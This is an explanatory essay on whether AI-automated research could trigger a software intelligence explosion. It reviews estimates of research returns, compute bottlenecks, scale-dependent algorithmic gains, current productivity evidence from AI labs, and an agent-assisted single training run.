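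The model above assumes that AI can do every research task. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) instead assumes that AI can do only some of them. A 1% rise in the level of technology increases the AI research input from each unit of compute by η% and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. If people still do 20% of the tasks and μ is 0.5, a 10% rise reduces their share to about 19%. Because the tasks complement one another, those left to people can slow research overall. The paper's model does not account for compute shortages in training or experiments.

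### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before automation by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson collected these estimates, all but the last from an analysis by Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (efficiency in using data) | 1.6 |
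| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these fields. The estimate for this field measures research effort by the number of people who had published on both computer vision and deep learning. Its 90% interval, 0.8 to 2.4, includes the threshold.

The last estimate is much rougher. Across families of algorithms, the median efficiency gain on large problems was 28% a year. Employment in programming and the number of computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7% a year, but few of those programmers were trying to invent better algorithms.

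The image recognition estimate also measures reductions in training compute, whereas the toy example depends on reductions in the compute needed to run a model. By the Chinchilla rule, a model that can be half the size also needs half as many training tokens, so it takes a quarter of the compute to train but half the compute to run. If every improvement worked this way, an r of 1.4 for training would be only 0.7 for running. Eth and Davidson expect the two rates to be closer than that, since some techniques, such as distillation, mainly reduce the compute needed to run a model. In OpenAI's image recognition data, the doubling times were similar, at 16 months for training and 15 for running.

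Eth and Davidson then adjust for what the estimates omit. Fine-tuning, tools and faster text generation might double r, and new capabilities might double it again, so their best guess for r is 1 to 4, which they lower to 0.5 to 2 for fixed hardware. They put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30–60% if hardware stays fixed and society does not intervene. These adjustments are judgments, and they largely determine whether the final range lies above or below 1.

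None of these estimates isolates architecture. "Software" here includes data, training recipe, fine-tuning and the programs around a model, so r could be above 1 for software as a whole even if architecture alone gives much lower returns.

### Experiments need chips

Researchers had more and more computing power for experiments during the years these estimates cover. Dividing progress by the growth in researchers therefore attributes to researchers gains that may have needed the extra computing power. If the number of AI researchers grew a thousandfold on fixed hardware, each would have a thousandth as much compute to test ideas.

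Eth and Davidson think AI researchers could partly work around the hardware limit. They could design experiments more carefully, stop unpromising ones early and concentrate on methods that need little compute, such as prompting. They could also learn from small models, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But OpenAI was extrapolating the performance of a design it had already chosen. To compare unfamiliar architectures this way, researchers would need a series of training runs for each one.

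Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well research labor can replace compute. They combine the two into a single quantity, research effort:

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here K is research compute, L is labor and γ sets the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. The table shows how research effort changes if labor grows 1,000-fold while compute stays fixed, assuming the two inputs have equal weight.

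| σ | Growth in research effort | Most that extra labor could ever achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | no growth |
| 0.5 | 2× | 2× |
| 0.89 | 16× | about 300× |
| 1 | 32× | no limit |
| 2.58 | 330× | no limit |

If σ is above 1, an explosion still requires r > 1. If σ is exactly 1, r must exceed 2 when the inputs have equal weight. If σ is below 1, research effort eventually hits a ceiling. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as software improves, and in that case human researchers could have caused one without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

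They estimated σ from how companies responded to prices. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and a company that can easily replace researchers with compute should shift strongly towards compute. The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 yearly observations. The estimate was 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which means labor and compute are good substitutes.

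Whitfill and Wu also tried a version in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models. It replaces research compute with the number of such experiments a company can afford. The largest models grew so quickly that the price of each experiment rose faster than wages, even though the price of compute fell. The estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labor achieves nothing without more experiments.

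Neither result is secure. Calculating compute prices differently lowers the first estimate to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe this result as qualitatively similar, but it moves the estimate from above 1 to below 1. The practical difference may be modest, since the ceiling at 0.89 is about 300 times the starting effort.

The second estimate has a more serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had little data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. That assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. Training compute also enters both sides of the regression, so the regression's close fit (it explains 98% of the variance) is weak evidence for this version of the model.

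The two versions also differ on whether better algorithms relieve the shortage of compute. Eth and Davidson point out that with better algorithms each experiment needs less compute, so the same chips can run more experiments. This holds if the experiments stay the same size. But if they have to keep up with the best models, better algorithms raise the effective compute of the experiments and the models equally, and the number of experiments stays the same.

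The second version probably fits architecture better than it fits data filtering or prompting, because small models are a less reliable guide to how an architecture will perform at large scale. Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many software innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale.

Training time could also slow the loop. New prompts or tools can improve an existing model immediately, but a new architecture usually requires training a new model. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first training run takes two months and each later one takes 90% as long as the last, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. But laboratories would have to use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run instead of enlarging the model. Davidson estimates that retraining would make the path from full automation to superhuman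 AI up to three times as long.

### What scale dependence does to the argument

Some improvements, such as the move from LSTMs to transformers, bring larger gains at larger compute budgets. Researchers with fixed hardware may not notice such an improvement, because its advantage is small in the models they can train. Even if they find it, they can't get its full benefit until they have more compute.

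Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use an extreme case in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* to show how fixed compute can limit the gains from better algorithms. In the usual formula, capability is A × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. In their alternative, it is min(A, T) × T, so better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to use them. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 lifts capability from 1,000 to 10,000 in both formulas. Raising A again, to 1,000, lifts capability to 100,000 in the usual formula but leaves it at 10,000 in the alternative.

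The alternative is deliberately extreme, and nobody has shown that progress is limited that strictly. In a less extreme case, Forethought calculates that algorithmic efficiency would double every 13 months at fixed compute, instead of about every 7. For the same research effort, this would nearly halve r, which is about the same reduction that Eth and Davidson made for fixed hardware, from 1–4 to 0.5–2. Halving r may not be enough, because developers can replace the LSTM only once.

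Forethought also argues that scale dependence could make an explosion more likely. Suppose AI takes over research when the largest training runs use 10³² FLOP instead of 10²⁷. The automated researchers could then look for designs that would have been useless at the smaller scale. Few people would have looked for such designs before, so past progress would be a poor guide to how much the automated researchers might find.

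This is a good reason to doubt extrapolations in either direction, but Forethought argues for large undiscovered gains mostly by analogy. For example, it notes that the human brain is largely a scaled-up primate brain yet can do much that other primates' brains cannot. Even a large stock of undiscovered designs would also shrink as researchers found them. With hardware fixed, progress could surge and then stall until more compute makes further designs worthwhile.

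In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho suggests another correction that would raise r. In the usual models, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, but he thinks the true factor is nearer 10. If research effort grew at the same rate as before, this would multiply r by about 2.1 (log 10 divided by log 3). He is unsure how far back the faster rate applies, because it may be due in large part to recent advances in post-training.

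Ho also argues that these models leave out training compute as a source of software progress and so overstate what researchers contribute. After weighing the two corrections, he considers an explosion less likely than he did before, but he still gives about a 15% chance of software improving 100,000-fold in a year. He thinks the shortage of compute may matter less for improving data, because AI could perhaps build better reinforcement learning tasks without larger training runs. If so, software could improve rapidly with little contribution from architecture.

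Hardware is unlikely to stay fixed in practice. Cunningham and colleagues add a slower loop in which better AI raises revenue, which pays for more chips, which improve AI further. If the largest design gains need more compute, this loop also determines when developers can achieve them.

### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities to test whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or compute:

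return to research × research effort gained from better AI × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

They estimate the first quantity at about 1, because algorithms improved about 3× a year while staff and experimental compute grew at about the same rate. They estimate the third quantity at 6.5, measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The condition therefore holds if each extra point on the index raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

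To estimate how much AI currently adds to research effort, Cunningham and colleagues compare two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the benefit to engineers was uncertain. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude, or about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not currently strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but seems to be getting stronger.

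The threshold depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. The table repeats the calculation with other rates that Cunningham and colleagues cite, keeping the growth in research effort at 3× a year.

| Yearly algorithmic progress | Source of the rate | Return to research | Gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | Gundlach and colleagues, small scale | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5× | Gundlach and colleagues, frontier scale | 0.83 | 18% |
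| 3× | Ho and colleagues | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10× | Ho's guess for Epoch AI | 2.1 | 7% |

With Ho's 10×, the 9% gain per point would meet the threshold. But Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the reported fourfold increase is very likely too high. Faster work on some tasks also does not speed up all research equally. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4× to 2×. A 2× gain over the same 16 points would be about 4% per point, which is below every threshold in the table. Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion is reasonable for now, though it rests on self-reports and a rough model.

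Other company figures show that AI is doing more research work, but not that progress has accelerated. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

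Lines of code measure how much code is written rather than how much is discovered, and compute used for AI coding is an input to research. If research inputs have recently grown much faster than algorithms have improved, the return to research has fallen, which raises the threshold for improvements to compound. None of these figures separates work on architecture from work on data, kernels or other software.

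### Uneven progress across research tasks

Even if the feedback becomes strong enough for improvements to compound, it may later weaken. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with work that takes few resources to check than with architecture. They predict "growth spurts" that fade as AI exhausts the easier gains.

Suppose two parts of a process each take 50 units of compute. If AI makes the first part 100 times more efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 50.5. Further work on that part can save at most another 0.5 units, however productive the AI researchers become. If architecture determines how much compute the other part uses, progress will slow until AI can improve architecture too.

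The loop could also improve AI's ability to do research without improving its other abilities as much. An agent might get better at finding designs that score well on benchmarks while remaining poor at work that is harder to measure.

### A loop around a single training run

Even a well-funded group may be able to afford only one full training run. *No Second Run* (2026), a report by SII and Xinxu AI, describes how AI agents helped a team train a language model from scratch under this constraint. The model, 801-30B-A3B, is a mixture of experts with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of which are active for each token. The team trained it on 11.8 trillion tokens over three months. Training took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP by the 6ND rule, counting only active parameters, which is roughly a sixteenth of the compute for DeepSeek-V3.

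The team could not settle every question with small trial runs, and testing how architecture, training recipe, data and software interact could take as much compute as the main run. They therefore used agents in smaller loops that took little compute to repeat.

Some agents traced faults in the training software and data. In one case, a penalty meant to balance work among the model's experts interacted badly with the optimizer's settings. Other agents built and tested tools for collecting and filtering text. A shared record listed what each team had tried, including failures, so that agents and people did not repeat earlier work.

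The team made two pilot runs before the main one. After one trillion tokens, average scores on 22 benchmarks were 47.8 in the first pilot, 52.0 in the second and 56.8 in the main run, which are gains of 4.2 and then 4.8 points. Two gains are too few to show acceleration, and a newly formed team would probably have improved with practice anyway.

*No Second Run* treats the whole project, including its people and software, as the system that improves itself, which is close to Drexler's view of recursive improvement. The model being trained did not do the research, so its higher scores do not show that a better model produced a better researcher. The results also come from the developers themselves. Because they changed the data and training recipe together, the scores cannot show how much either contributed, let alone how much architecture did.
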